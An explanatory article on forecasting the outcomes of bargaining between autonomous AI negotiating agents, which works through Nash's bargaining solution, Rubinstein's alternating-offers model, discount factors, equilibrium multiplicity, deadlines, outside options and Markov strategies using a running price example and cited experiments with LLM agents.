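# Forecasting negotiated outcomes between autonomous AI agents

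## What is being forecast when two AI agents negotiate?

In automated negotiation, computer programs bargain on behalf of the people or firms that deploy them, making offers and deciding whether to accept the ones they receive. A forecast of such a negotiation is a claim, made before it ends, about whether the two programs will reach a deal, on what terms, and how long they will take. Economists have studied the same question for human bargainers since the 1950s, mostly with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Most of the vocabulary used for negotiation between AI agents comes from that work.

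Suppose a seller agent and a buyer agent bargain over the price of an item. The seller can supply it at a cost of $100, and the buyer acts for someone to whom it is worth $200. At a price of $150, each side gains $50. At $180, the seller gains $80 and the buyer $20. The two gains always add up to $100. This sum is the surplus, which is what the parties gain together if they agree, compared with no deal. Every price between $100 and $200 leaves both better off than no deal, so they share an interest in agreeing but have opposed interests in the price.

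The question has become practical because firms have begun to use agents on one side of real deals, and researchers have run negotiations with agents on both sides. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers, a claim based on Pactum's own website. It also cites a competition in which AI agents held more than 180,000 negotiations with one another. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees. Full delegation is still far from routine, though. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), a vendor's account of its own demonstration, describes agents that complete transactions as "not practical yet", partly because people do not trust them to settle binding prices.

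### What a forecast can be about

Before the talks begin, four things in the example are uncertain: whether the agents will agree, how many rounds an agreement will take, what price will divide the surplus, and how much of the $100 will be lost. Breakdown loses all of it, and delay loses part of it if waiting is costly. If a contract covers more than price, the agents can also waste surplus by choosing bad terms, such as too small a quantity.

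A good forecast of one of these quantities may be useless for another. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations over quantity and payment between agents built on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time, but they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25, and the delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the best attainable surplus. A forecaster who predicted agreement every time would have been right in almost 99% of cases and still missed this loss. (Liang and Xu chose their costs of delay as a stress test, so the percentages do not estimate what waiting costs a real firm.) The weaker models in these experiments also sometimes accepted contracts that lost money for one side, so a forecaster can't assume that the price will fall between $100 and $200.

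A forecast can also concern an agent's next move instead of the final result. In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) try to predict whether an agent will accept an offer and, when it makes one, what it will offer. One could chain such predictions into a forecast of the whole negotiation, but errors in earlier steps would carry over into later ones.

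A forecast of any quantity can take several forms. "They will agree on $150 in the first round" is a point forecast, which predicts a single outcome. "The price will lie between $110 and $190" gives a range of possible outcomes. A probability distribution gives the chance of each outcome, including failure to agree.

Game theory often predicts a set of possible outcomes, which is less informative than a probability distribution over them. Suppose that the buyer's owner could skip the bargaining and pay a fixed catalogue price of $160, but has to choose beforehand. Knowing that the bargained price will lie between $110 and $190 does not help the owner choose. If there is a 90% chance of $120 and a 10% chance of $190, the average price is $127 and bargaining is better on average. If the chances are reversed, the average is $183 and the catalogue price is better. Both distributions fit the same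 set. A set is also hard to prove wrong, because only an outcome outside it counts against it. A forecast of "somewhere between $100 and $200" is nearly always safe but almost uninformative, whereas an observer can score a distribution against the frequencies of outcomes in many negotiations.

### What each side stands to gain or lose

The disagreement outcome is what each party gets if they don't reach an agreement. In the example it is zero for both, because the seller never incurs the cost and the buyer keeps the money.

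An outside option is an alternative that a party can leave the talks to take. Say another shop sells the same item for $160. The buyer can now gain $40 without the seller, so it has no reason to pay the seller more than $160. If the buyer can still go to the shop after the talks fail, its disagreement outcome rises from zero to $40, and the surplus shrinks from $100 to $60. Outside options differ between experiments. In the negotiation game of Shapira and colleagues, a player who walks away gets zero, so the option does little except end the game early. In the bargaining game of *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026), each player receives a random outside offer at the start, so a forecaster who does not know those offers does not know the size of the surplus either.

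An agent's discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the share of an agreement's value remaining after one round of delay. Patient agents have a discount factor near 1. If both agents have a factor of 0.9, agreeing on a price of $150 is worth $50 to each of them in round one but only 50 × 0.9² = $40.50 in round three, so the delay costs the pair $19. If the buyer's factor is instead 0.8 and the seller's stays at 0.9, the buyer's $50 shrinks to $32 over the same two rounds and the joint loss grows to $27.50.

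An AI agent, unlike a person bargaining for herself, can be instructed to act as if delay mattered more or less to its principal (the person or firm it acts for) than it really does. Liang and Xu therefore separate the principal's real cost of delay from the discount factor in the agent's instructions. For example, a buyer who would lose a lot by waiting can tell its agent to bargain as if it would lose little. In Liang and Xu's experiments, where both agents knew both instructed discount factors, these factors influenced the split more than anything else the design varied. So a forecaster needs the instructed discount factor to predict the agent's behaviour, and the real cost of delay to work out what the deal is worth to the principal.

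Private information means facts that only one party knows. Suppose the seller cannot tell whether the item is worth $200 or only $130 to the buyer. If it asks $150, it may lose a sale that would have created $30 of surplus. If it asks $120, it may give up $80 that the buyer would have paid. It can start high and lower its price to find out which kind of buyer it faces, but that takes time. Delay and breakdown can therefore happen even when neither party has made a mistake.

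The forecast also depends on what the forecaster knows. Shapira and colleagues give their predictor only what is public at the moment of decision and withhold every private value. A marketplace operator who knows both sides' limits could give a sharper forecast of the same negotiation.

### Strategies and equilibria

A history is everything the agents have said and done in the negotiation so far. A strategy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in every situation it may face. A strategy that a machine has learned is usually called a policy. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) stress in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* that "every" includes situations that will never arise if the agent follows the strategy.

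How an agent would respond to offers that are never made can determine the price. If the buyer would reject anything above $150, a seller who knows this asks $150 and the buyer accepts. The transcript shows only that offer and the acceptance, so nobody can tell from it whether the buyer would have taken $180. Logs of past negotiations show an agent's policy only in the situations that arose.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest procedure, the seller makes one offer and the buyer accepts it or the talks end. In one Nash equilibrium of this procedure, the seller asks $120, and the buyer's strategy is to accept $120 or less and refuse anything higher. The seller would earn less by lowering its ask and would sell nothing by raising it. The buyer cannot improve on its strategy either, given that the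 ask is $120. The same reasoning works for any other threshold between $100 and $200. In another Nash equilibrium, the buyer refuses everything and the seller asks $200, so they make no deal.

Most of these equilibria rest on an empty threat. If the seller did ask $150, the buyer would face a choice between gaining $50 and gaining nothing, and it would accept. A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats: its strategies must remain a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that the strategies themselves prevent. In the one-offer game only one equilibrium passes this test, and in it the seller asks $200 and the buyer accepts. Why would the buyer accept a price that leaves it nothing? If it refused exactly $200 while accepting everything below, the seller would have no best price, since for any ask under $200 a slightly higher one would earn more. (With prices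 in whole dollars a second equilibrium appears, in which the buyer refuses $200 and the seller asks $199.)

This is a poor forecast of what people do. Osborne and Rubinstein report how about 19,000 students answered a hypothetical question about dividing $100 with another person. Around half proposed an equal split, and only about 11% offered the other person $0 or $1. Osborne and Rubinstein point to the assumed preferences, since many people care about fairness and resent insulting offers, and do not take the answers as a refutation of subgame perfection. The same caution applies to software. An equilibrium depends on the preferences assumed for the agents, so if an agent's behaviour does not track its owner's profit, the price it negotiates may be far from the predicted one even if the mathematics is correct.

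A small change in the rules can also eliminate the single answer. Osborne and Rubinstein show that if the seller can repeat its offers indefinitely, with no deadline and no loss from delay, every split of the surplus is the outcome of some subgame perfect equilibrium, and so is a permanent failure to agree. Multiplicity means that one game has several equilibria with different outcomes. Equilibrium selection is the problem of determining which of them the agents will play.

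One way to reduce the number of candidates is to restrict what a strategy may depend on. A Markov strategy depends only on the current state, which is the part of the history that affects what the agents can still do and gain. When the seller has just asked $145 and four rounds remain, the state contains that ask, the number of rounds left and any outside option. It excludes the seller's earlier prices because the buyer can no longer accept them. One practical reason for studying Markov strategies, according to *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001), is that they often eliminate many of a game's equilibria, which makes the model better at predicting.

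The buyer's rule "accept any price below $150" is Markov, but adding "unless the seller has ever raised its price" makes it non-Markov. Suppose one seller asks $170, then $160, then $145, and another asks $160, then $170, then $145. The state at the third ask is the same in both negotiations, so a buyer with the Markov rule accepts both times. A buyer with the other rule refuses the second seller's $145 because that seller once raised its price, although refusing may cost the buyer $55. An observer who looked only at the state would forecast the same response from the second buyer in both negotiations and be wrong in one.

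In a game with private information, the distinction is harder to make because earlier prices may reveal something about the seller's cost. Maskin and Tirole note that the appropriate version of the concept then lets players update their beliefs from each other's behaviour.

### Hand-written, trained and prompted agents

How an agent got its rule affects how an observer can predict its behavior. The oldest method is to write the rule by hand, for example to start at $190, drop by $10 a round, and never go below $110. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes a modern version, in which fixed code computes every number and the language model, if there is one, only writes the messages. Anyone who has the code and its inputs can run it to get the next offer.

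Cognizant's demonstration goes further and replaces the haggling with a formula. Both sides submit their limits to a coded intermediary, which picks the price that maximises the product of their gains, known in economics as the Nash bargaining solution. If the buyer's ceiling is $200, the seller's floor is $100 and the catalogue price is at least $200, the price is $150. Anyone who knows the limits can calculate the outcome and doesn't need to forecast it.

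Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error. The agent bargains many times and receives a reward after each attempt, such as its profit, and training makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. The designer picks the reward and the training partners but does not write the policy, and may be unable to work it out from the finished system. Designers also use the word "state" more loosely, for any information they feed into the policy. In *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (2024), where two players repeatedly name the sums they want, a learning player's state includes both players' demands from the previous round. Those demands do not change how much money is available now, but they are worth knowing because the opponent reacts to them, for example by demanding more after a round in which some money went unclaimed.

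An LLM agent uses a large language model to make decisions, and its owner steers it with a prompt, written instructions that may state what the item is worth and how hard to bargain. The model normally receives the transcript before each move, so its policy can depend on any part of the history, including the other side's tone. It may also respond differently when the same history occurs twice. A forecast for such an agent is therefore naturally a probability distribution, even when the forecaster has access to the model and the prompt.

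Real agents mix these methods. Shapira and colleagues' data include 13 language models that bargained under identical prompts. They also include 91 agents from a student competition, which all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite but had different prompts, control code and hand-written fallback rules. In a real market, an unfamiliar counterpart would usually disclose none of these details, so the forecaster would have to work from its offers and messages alone.

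## When does bargaining theory predict one outcome, and when many?

For years, most economists thought that knowing what two bargainers wanted was not enough to predict their deal. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) recall in their survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that economists relied instead on a vague notion of "bargaining ability". John Nash in 1950 and Ariel Rubinstein in 1982 each gave a definite answer, Nash from general principles and Rubinstein from a detailed model of offers and counter-offers. Both answers rest on easily violated assumptions, and some small changes to Rubinstein's model make nearly every division of the surplus an equilibrium.

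### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash asked which agreement would satisfy four conditions, or axioms, that he thought a solution should meet, without modelling the bargaining procedure. Efficiency requires that no other possible agreement would be better for both parties. Symmetry requires that parties in identical positions gain equally. Scale invariance means that the agreement does not depend on the units used to measure each party's gains. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that removing agreements the parties would not have chosen leaves their choice unchanged. Nash proved that the only rule meeting all four conditions is to choose the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement outcome.

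In the running example, where the item costs the seller $100 and is worth $200 to the buyer, the rule gives a price of $150. The product of the gains at that price is 50 × 50 = 2,500, compared with 60 × 40 = 2,400 at $160. If the buyer has a disagreement outcome of $40, only its gain above $40 counts, and the price that maximizes the product falls to $130. At that price, each side gains $30 more than it would without a deal.

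Nash measured gains in utility, which reflects a party's attitude to risk as well as money. Suppose the buyer dislikes risk and values a gain at its square root, so it would accept a certain $25 in place of an even chance of $0 or $100. The price that maximises the product of the two parties' utility gains is then about $167. Dislike of risk therefore raises the price the buyer pays.

The axioms don't explain how two agents that each care only about their own gain would arrive at this price. Nash suggested testing a proposed solution by writing down the bargaining procedure as a game and checking whether the solution is an equilibrium of that game. Economists now call this the Nash program, and Rubinstein's model is its best-known success.

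### Rubinstein's alternating offers

In Rubinstein's model, the seller names a price and the buyer accepts or refuses. After each refusal, one round passes and they switch roles. This continues until someone accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. Both know the size of the surplus and both discount factors. Let the seller's discount factor be δ1 = 0.9 and the buyer's be δ2 = 0.8.

Call x the seller's share of the surplus in a round where the seller proposes, and y the buyer's share in a round where the buyer proposes. Assume for now that these shares never change. When the seller proposes, the buyer can refuse and get y one round later, which is worth δ2·y now. The seller must leave the buyer that much and has no reason to leave it more:

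1 − x = δ2·y

The same reasoning applies when the buyer proposes:

1 − y = δ1·x

Putting the second equation into the first gives 1 − x = δ2(1 − δ1·x), and solving for x gives

x = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1·δ2)

With the numbers above, x = 0.2 / 0.28 ≈ 0.714, so the seller asks for about $171.43 and the buyer accepts at once. If the buyer refused, it could offer $164.29 in the next round. The seller would accept, because gaining $64.29 then is worth as much to it as gaining $71.43 a round later (0.9 × $71.43 ≈ $64.29). The buyer would gain $35.71, but the delay would reduce the value of that gain to 0.8 × $35.71 ≈ $28.57, the same as it gets by accepting $171.43. If the buyer makes the first offer, the two agree on $164.29 at once.

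Going first is therefore worth about $7 here. Patience matters more, since raising the buyer's discount factor from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts the seller's opening price by about $19, from $171.43 to $152.63.

This shows that a subgame perfect equilibrium exists. Rubinstein proved that it is the only one, which rules out equilibria where the shares change with the history. Binmore and colleagues reproduce a short proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton that works by narrowing the range of possible outcomes.

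The buyer can never get more than the whole $100. Even a buyer who expects all of it in the next round values that at $80 now, so it will accept any offer above $80. The seller can therefore count on almost $20 whenever it proposes. Knowing this, the seller will refuse anything below 0.9 × $20 = $18 when the buyer proposes, so the buyer can get at most $82. That is worth $65.60 to the buyer one round earlier, which raises the seller's guaranteed amount to $34.40. Repeating the argument raises it to $44.77.

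A parallel argument lowers the upper limit on the seller's payoff from $100 to $92, then $86.24, then $82.09. Each pass closes 28% of the remaining distance, and the upper and lower limits converge on $71.43. The seller's payoff in any equilibrium must lie within all of these limits, however complicated the strategies are, so $71.43 is the only possible payoff.

Each pass of the proof requires each agent to be certain how the other would respond in rounds that never take place. An agent that stopped after three passes could conclude only that the seller's gain is between $44.77 and $82.09.

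### Faster offers and the link to Nash

If agents complete each bargaining round faster while their owners' daily costs of delay stay the same, each refusal wastes less value, so both discount factors per round move towards 1.

| Time between offers | Price if the seller proposes first | Price if the buyer proposes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $171.43 | $164.29 |
| 12 hours | $169.70 | $166.12 |
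| 1 hour | $168.08 | $167.78 |
| No delay (limit) | $167.93 | $167.93 |

The advantage of going first disappears, but the more patient side still gets the larger share. If r1 and r2 are the rates at which the seller and buyer lose value over time (about 10.5% and 22.3% a day here), the seller's share tends to r2 / (r1 + r2), which depends only on the ratio of the two rates.

This limit is a version of Nash's solution that maximises a weighted product of the gains. Each party's gain is raised to the power 1/r, so the more patient party has more weight. When the parties are equally patient, the weights are equal and the price is Nash's $150. Rubinstein's model thus gives a reason to expect Nash's answer from self-interested bargainers, at least under the model's rules.

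### What would an AI agent's discount factor be?

The textbook reason for discounting is that money received later earns less interest. For software that replies in seconds, this cost is close to nothing. Van Damme, Selten and Winter (1989), in *Alternating bid bargaining with a smallest money unit*, argue that a bid should take no more than a minute, and that a minute's interest is very small even on a large sum. At 10% annual interest, a minute's delay on $100 costs about two thousandths of a cent.

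In the formula, even this tiny cost has a large effect on the price. If the seller's owner faces an interest rate of 10% a year and the buyer's owner 20%, the limiting price is $166.67, although neither side would notice the cost of waiting another hour. A program written to solve Rubinstein's model would ask for this price, but an LLM agent whose prompt doesn't mention interest rates is much less likely to do so.

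A more realistic reason to hurry may be the risk that the talks collapse. Another customer might buy the item, the connection might fail, or the owner might lose interest. Binmore and colleagues describe a version of the model in which the parties don't mind waiting, but each refusal ends the talks with probability p. The mathematics is nearly the same, with 1 − p in place of the discount factor. Because both sides face the same risk, it makes their shares more equal.

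Adding a risk of breakdown to the daily rates in the table lowers the limiting price from $167.93 to about $150.57, according to Binmore and colleagues' formula for combining time and risk. This assumes that breakdowns occur at an average rate of five a day and leave both sides with no gain. For fast agents whose talks may fail at any moment, an even split is therefore a better theoretical forecast than one based on their owners' interest rates.

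An owner can also write a discount factor into the agent's instructions, as Liang and Xu did in their experiments. An agent told that it loses 10% per round has a factor of 0.9 even if each round takes only a second, so speeding up the exchange does not move the price towards the limit.

Finally, each message might carry a fixed cost, such as the price of the computation that produces it. This is a different model because the loss no longer depends on how much the agent stands to gain. Rubinstein also analysed it in 1982, and its predictions are extreme. If each round costs the seller one cent and the buyer two cents, and the seller proposes first, then in the only subgame perfect equilibrium the seller takes the entire surplus and the price is $200. If the costs are reversed, the seller gets one cent and the price is $100.01.

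If both costs are one cent, the model no longer predicts a single price. Rubinstein (2004), in *Problem Set 9 (Extensive Games III)*, asks students to prove that every division giving the first proposer at least the cost of one round is an equilibrium outcome. Here that means any price from $100.01 to $200. Binmore and colleagues say that some of these equilibria also involve delay. If message fees were the only cost of waiting, an owner who switched to a slightly cheaper language model could move the predicted price by almost $100. This is a good reason to distrust the bargaining model when fees are small.

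### Simultaneous demands

In the demand game that Nash published in 1953, each party names the sum it wants at the same moment, instead of taking turns. If the demands together fit within the surplus, each party gets what it asked for. Otherwise both get the disagreement outcome.

Suppose the seller demands $70 and the buyer $30. The seller would get less if it asked for less, and nothing if it asked for more. The same is true of the buyer, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to $50 and $50, or $99 and $1, so every exact division of the $100 is an equilibrium. Both parties demanding the whole $100 is an equilibrium too, because neither can get anything by lowering its demand alone.

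Requiring subgame perfection does not help, because this game has no later moves for anyone to make empty threats about. (Nash proposed a way to choose among the equilibria, by making the parties slightly unsure how large the surplus is.)

A procedure can have this structure without looking like a demand game. Cognizant's coded intermediary gives a unique price if both sides report their true limits. But suppose the owners know each other's true limits and can report whatever they like. If both report $180, the price is $180. A seller who reported a higher limit would lose the sale, and one who reported a lower limit would bring the price down. A buyer who reported a lower limit would lose the purchase, and one who reported a higher limit would push the price up. The same reasoning applies to any other price between $100 and $200, so each of those prices is also an equilibrium.

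### Three parties who must all agree

Rubinstein's result also holds only for two parties. Binmore and colleagues describe a counterexample by Shaked in which three parties take turns proposing a division of the surplus, and a proposal takes effect only if both of the others accept it. If the parties' common discount factor is at least 1/2, every division can be agreed immediately in some subgame perfect equilibrium.

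Suppose a seller, a buyer and a carrier are dividing $100, each with a discount factor of 0.8. All three expect the seller to get $10, the buyer $10 and the carrier $80. The seller proposes first but doesn't ask for more than $10.

The seller could propose $20 for itself, $15 for the buyer and $65 for the carrier. If refusing only led back to the expected division one round later, both would accept, because $15 is more than 0.8 × $10 and $65 is more than 0.8 × $80. To prevent this, the equilibrium strategies reward one of them for refusing. If the seller asks for more than its $10, everyone now expects the buyer to receive the whole $100 in the next round. That is worth $80 to the buyer today, so it rejects the $15, and the seller gets nothing instead of the $10 it could have had.

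The reward also has to be credible. The seller and the carrier must be willing to let the buyer take everything in the next round, and they are, because refusing would only lead to another round in which the buyer is expected to take everything. If one of them proposes something better for itself on its own turn, expectations change again in favour of someone else. For example, if the carrier offers the buyer $90, keeps $10 and leaves the seller with nothing, the players now expect the seller to get $100 after a refusal, so the seller refuses.

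The threshold is 1/2 because a proposer who keeps anything leaves less than $100 for the other two parties, so at least one of them receives less than $50. With a discount factor of at least 1/2, the promise of $100 in the next round is worth at least $50 now, which is enough to make that party refuse.

The scheme fails with two parties. A proposer who is supposed to be punished can offer the other party $95. If the discount factor is 0.8, nothing in the next round can be worth more than $80 to the other party, so it accepts and the proposer goes unpunished.

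Multiple equilibrium outcomes also require open-ended talks. In another of Rubinstein's exercises, one party makes a single offer and the other two accept or refuse it in turn. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium outcome, the proposer gets everything.

### Prices in whole dollars or cents

Rubinstein derived his result by assuming that the parties can divide the surplus as finely as they like. Real prices move in steps, and van Damme and colleagues show that this alone can stop the theory from predicting a single outcome.

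Suppose that the agents can name only whole-dollar prices and that each has a discount factor of 0.995. Rubinstein's formula would give a price of about $150. But suppose both agents always propose $190, the seller rejects anything lower, and the buyer rejects anything higher. Is the seller's threat to reject lower offers credible?

If the buyer offers $189, the seller would gain $89 by accepting. It expects to gain $90 in the next round if it refuses, which is worth 0.995 × $90 = $89.55 today, so it refuses. If the seller asks $191, the buyer would gain $9 by accepting. It expects to gain $10 in the next round, which is worth 0.995 × $10 = $9.95 today, so it also refuses. Neither can improve on $190 after any history, so the strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium.

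If prices could include cents, the buyer would offer $189.70. The seller would accept, because its gain of $89.70 would be more than $89.55, and the equilibrium would no longer hold. Rubinstein's proof depends on such small deviations being possible.

A party whose share is s dollars loses (1 − δ)·s dollars by waiting a round for it. The smallest cut the other side can propose is one dollar, so the party refuses any cut if (1 − δ)·s is less than 1. No share of a $100 surplus exceeds $100, so when δ is above 0.99, this condition holds for every share and every whole-dollar split is an equilibrium. With δ = 0.985, these simple strategies support only splits in which neither side gets more than $66.

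The threshold is higher when the sum is divided in cents, but fast agents can easily pass it. Van Damme and colleagues calculated the largest sum for which every division is an equilibrium, assuming that interest of 10% a year is the only cost of delay. That sum is $36.50 if offers come a day apart, $876 at an hour apart, about $52,600 at a minute, and about $3.2 million at a second.

These equilibria also make delay possible, because the parties can use the worst of them as a punishment. For example, both parties might expect to agree on $150 in round 50, and expect that if either makes a different proposal before then, play will switch to the equilibrium in which that party gets nothing. Neither then has a reason to make a different proposal earlier. Van Damme and colleagues prove that an equilibrium can produce any agreement in any round, as long as at least one side would receive something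 from it.

Binmore and colleagues acknowledge the problem but doubt that it matters much in practice, because they think people usually notice finer differences in money than in the cost of a short delay. Van Damme and colleagues concede that neither a cent nor a second's interest would affect real bargainers. But they object that Rubinstein's model includes the interest and leaves out the cent, even though the two have opposing effects.

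Whether bargaining theory predicts one outcome or many for AI agents depends on how large the cost of delay is compared with the smallest unit of money. Van Damme and colleagues show that when both sides have the same discount factor δ, the first proposer's best and worst equilibrium payoffs differ by less than that unit divided by 1 − δ. If prices are in cents and the instructions set δ at 0.9, the gap is under ten cents, and Rubinstein's prediction is nearly exact. If δ is 0.99, perhaps because each refusal carries a 1% risk of breakdown, the gap is still under a dollar. The theory no longer gives a narrow prediction when an agent has no instructed discount factor, no real risk of breakdown and a counterpart that replies in seconds, because δ is then very close to 1.

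### Harmful actions during the talks

In all of these models, only time passes between offers, but often a party can also hurt the other in the meantime. Fernandez and Glazer (1991), in *Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents*, study a union and a firm that bargain over a wage contract, where the union decides in each period whether to strike. They find subgame perfect equilibria in which the union strikes for several periods before the two sides agree, although both are fully rational and informed. Fernandez and Glazer suggest that tariff wars, debt negotiations and wars in general may have a similar explanation.

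For example, suppose a supplier's agent and a customer's agent are renegotiating the fee for an online service that creates $100 of value each month. Under the old fee, the supplier gains $20 a month and the customer $80. The agents take turns proposing a permanent new split, starting with the supplier's agent. The old fee stays in force until they agree, but the supplier can suspend the service for a month, leaving both sides with nothing that month. Both sides have a monthly discount factor of 0.9.

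In one equilibrium, the supplier never suspends the service and the customer never pays more than the old fee. Suspending would cost the supplier $20 and change nothing afterwards, so the supplier has no reason to do it. The split stays at $20 for the supplier and $80 for the customer.

In another equilibrium, the supplier suspends the service after every refusal. Disagreement then costs both sides everything, as in Rubinstein's model, and the supplier's first proposal gives it $52.63 a month. Suspending costs the supplier $20, but the threat is credible because if the supplier ever fails to suspend when it should, both agents switch to the first equilibrium and it never gets more than $20 a month again.

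These two equilibria can support a third, in which the agents delay agreement even though the delay helps neither of them. They make unacceptable proposals for two months while the service is down, then agree on $30 for the supplier and $70 for the customer. If the supplier departs from this plan, they switch to the equilibrium in which it gets $20, and if the customer departs, they switch to the one in which the supplier always suspends. After discounting, following the plan is worth the equivalent of $24.30 a month to the supplier, more than the $20 it would get by departing. The customer could depart in the second month, but it would then get at most $52.63 a month, while waiting for the $70 is worth $63 a month.

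Both would be better off if they signed the same contract in the first month, but the supplier can't safely propose it. In this equilibrium, the customer would treat an early offer of $30 as a sign that the suspensions are over and refuse to pay more than the old fee. Neither side is hiding anything or has miscalculated, though an observer who saw two months of lost service might assume one or the other.

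### Deadlines and exits

The models so far allow unlimited rounds, but many automated negotiations have a maximum. If the parties know the limit and money is finely divisible, they can reason backwards from the last round, which gives a single prediction. The discount factors determine how much the limit affects the price.

With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, a distant deadline barely changes the price. If the seller proposes first and the buyer makes the last proposal in round 20, the price is about $168.75. If there is one more round, the seller makes the last proposal and the price is about $172.50. Both prices are close to $171.43, the price when there is no deadline.

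If both discount factors are 0.999, the price depends almost entirely on who proposes in the final round. With 20 rounds it is about $100.99, and with 21 it is about $199.01. Waiting until the final round reduces the value of the surplus so little that the final proposer can hold out for nearly all of it. The prediction is unique, but there is the same reason to doubt it as to doubt the prediction for a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, which people do not follow.

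If money is infinitely divisible, the last proposer's advantage fades as the limit on rounds gets longer. But when money has a smallest unit and the discount factor is above van Damme and colleagues' threshold, the last proposer gets almost everything, even with a limit of a million rounds. Under the same conditions but with no limit, any division is possible. So a forecaster has to know whether the software stops after some number of rounds, and whether the agents know that it does.

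The right to leave the talks matters in a similar way. If both discount factors are 0.9 and the seller proposes first, the price is $152.63 when nobody can leave. If the buyer can refuse an offer and buy the item at another shop for $160, the price in the alternating-offers model is still $152.63. The buyer gains $47.37 by bargaining and only $40 at the shop, so its threat to leave is not credible. Nash's solution with a disagreement outcome of $40, by contrast, gave a price of $130. If the shop charges $140, the buyer would gain $60 there, so the seller has to match that price.

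Binmore and colleagues conclude from this that, in general, an option a party can choose to take only sets a minimum on what it will accept. The disagreement outcome in Nash's formula should instead be what the party receives while the talks drag on, or when an outside event ends them. If a dropped connection would end the talks and leave the buyer to buy from the $160 shop, and the risk of such an event is the main drawback of refusing an offer, then $130 is the right prediction after all.

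Exactly when a party can leave also matters. In the version above, a buyer always hears an offer before leaving, so the seller has a last chance to keep the buyer. Shaked studied what happens if a party can leave right after the other side refuses its offer. That party can then call its offer final, and there is one kind of equilibrium in which the other side believes this and another in which it does not. Shaked had in mind markets where traders make binding deals quickly over the telephone. An AI agent that can send an offer and close the session on refusal is in the same position.

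### Which of these conditions do AI negotiations meet?

A one-off purchase between two agents that take turns making offers is the closest match to Rubinstein's model. In experiments, the researcher can set the discount factors, tell both agents what they are and calculate a single theoretical price. Commercial agents seldom have known discount factors, so a forecaster using the formula has to estimate the loss from delay and the risk of breakdown from outside. If both are tiny, the exact price the formula gives is unreliable.

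Continuing relationships are more likely to meet Fernandez and Glazer's condition. Contracts for cloud computing, data access or regular deliveries come up for renewal while the service is running, and one side can often slow the service or withhold payment during the negotiation. The owner decides whether the agent has the authority to do this. If the agent can only send messages, the owner can still do it.

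Three-party bargaining arises when, say, a buyer, a supplier and a carrier must all sign one contract, but not when a buyer's agent negotiates with several suppliers separately and needs only one to agree. Shaked's result also depends on every party having a veto, so it does not cover majority voting.

Rubinstein assumed that each side knows the other's gains and costs of delay. This is false in almost every real case, since owners normally keep their limits secret. Private information generally makes it harder to predict a single outcome, because there may be more than one consistent way to interpret an offer.

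## Does assuming Markov strategies restore a single prediction?

In Shaked's three-party game, every division can be an equilibrium because the parties remember who made a greedy proposal and reward another party for refusing it. Parties with Markov strategies can't do this because the state after a refusal is the same whatever the proposal was. There is still $100 to divide, and the same party proposes next. With a discount factor of 0.8, the only equilibrium left gives the proposer $40.98, the party that proposes next 0.8 times as much ($32.79), and the third party 0.8 times that ($26.23).

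For this reason, modellers often consider only equilibria in Markov strategies. The agents can still use any strategy, so each agent's Markov strategy must be at least as good for it as every alternative, including those that depend on the history. But the assumption does not always lead to a single prediction. It doesn't help when prices move in whole dollars, because an agent that always proposes $190 is using a Markov strategy. It also fails badly when each agreement stays in force until the parties replace it.

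### A majority game where the assumption works

*Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) models a legislature that divides a fixed budget among its members. In each round, a lottery picks one member to propose a division, and everyone votes on it. If a majority accepts, the game ends. Otherwise the lottery picks a proposer again, possibly the same one, and the delay reduces the value of the budget.

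Suppose five agents divide $100 in this way with a discount factor of 0.9. If their strategies are stationary, a failed proposal leaves them with the same prospects as before. By symmetry, each agent expects $20 on average from a new round, which is worth $18 now. Each therefore votes for any proposal that gives it at least $18. The proposer needs two votes besides its own, so it offers two agents $18 each, offers the other two nothing, and keeps $64.

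This prediction gives exact amounts, but only probabilities for who receives them. If proposers choose their partners at random, each agent has a 20% chance of $64, a 40% chance of $18 and a 40% chance of nothing. These average to the $20 that the argument assumed. Baron and Ferejohn's model gives the same first-round proposal if talks last at most two rounds. The proposer in the second round can take everything, so each agent again expects $20 from waiting.

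When strategies can depend on the history, any division of the $100 can be an equilibrium outcome. Take the division in which agent 1 gets everything, and suppose the lottery picks agent 2 to propose. Agent 2 is supposed to propose this division, although it would get nothing. It could instead offer each of the other four agents slightly less than $25 and keep the few cents left over. But under the equilibrium strategies, if that proposal fails, the next proposer will divide the $100 equally among agents 3, 4 and 5. Each of them would then get $33.33, which is worth $30 today, so all three vote against agent 2's proposal and it fails.

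Agent 2 can't find a better bribe. Whatever it offers, the three worst-treated of the other four agents get at most $75 between them, and the strategies can give those three $100 in the next round, worth $90 today, if they reject the offer. If the next proposer doesn't offer them that $100, the others punish it instead. Baron and Ferejohn prove that such equilibria exist for legislatures of n ≥ 5 members when the discount factor is below 1 and above (n + 2) / (2(n − 1)). For five members the threshold is 0.875, so a factor of 0.9 is high enough.

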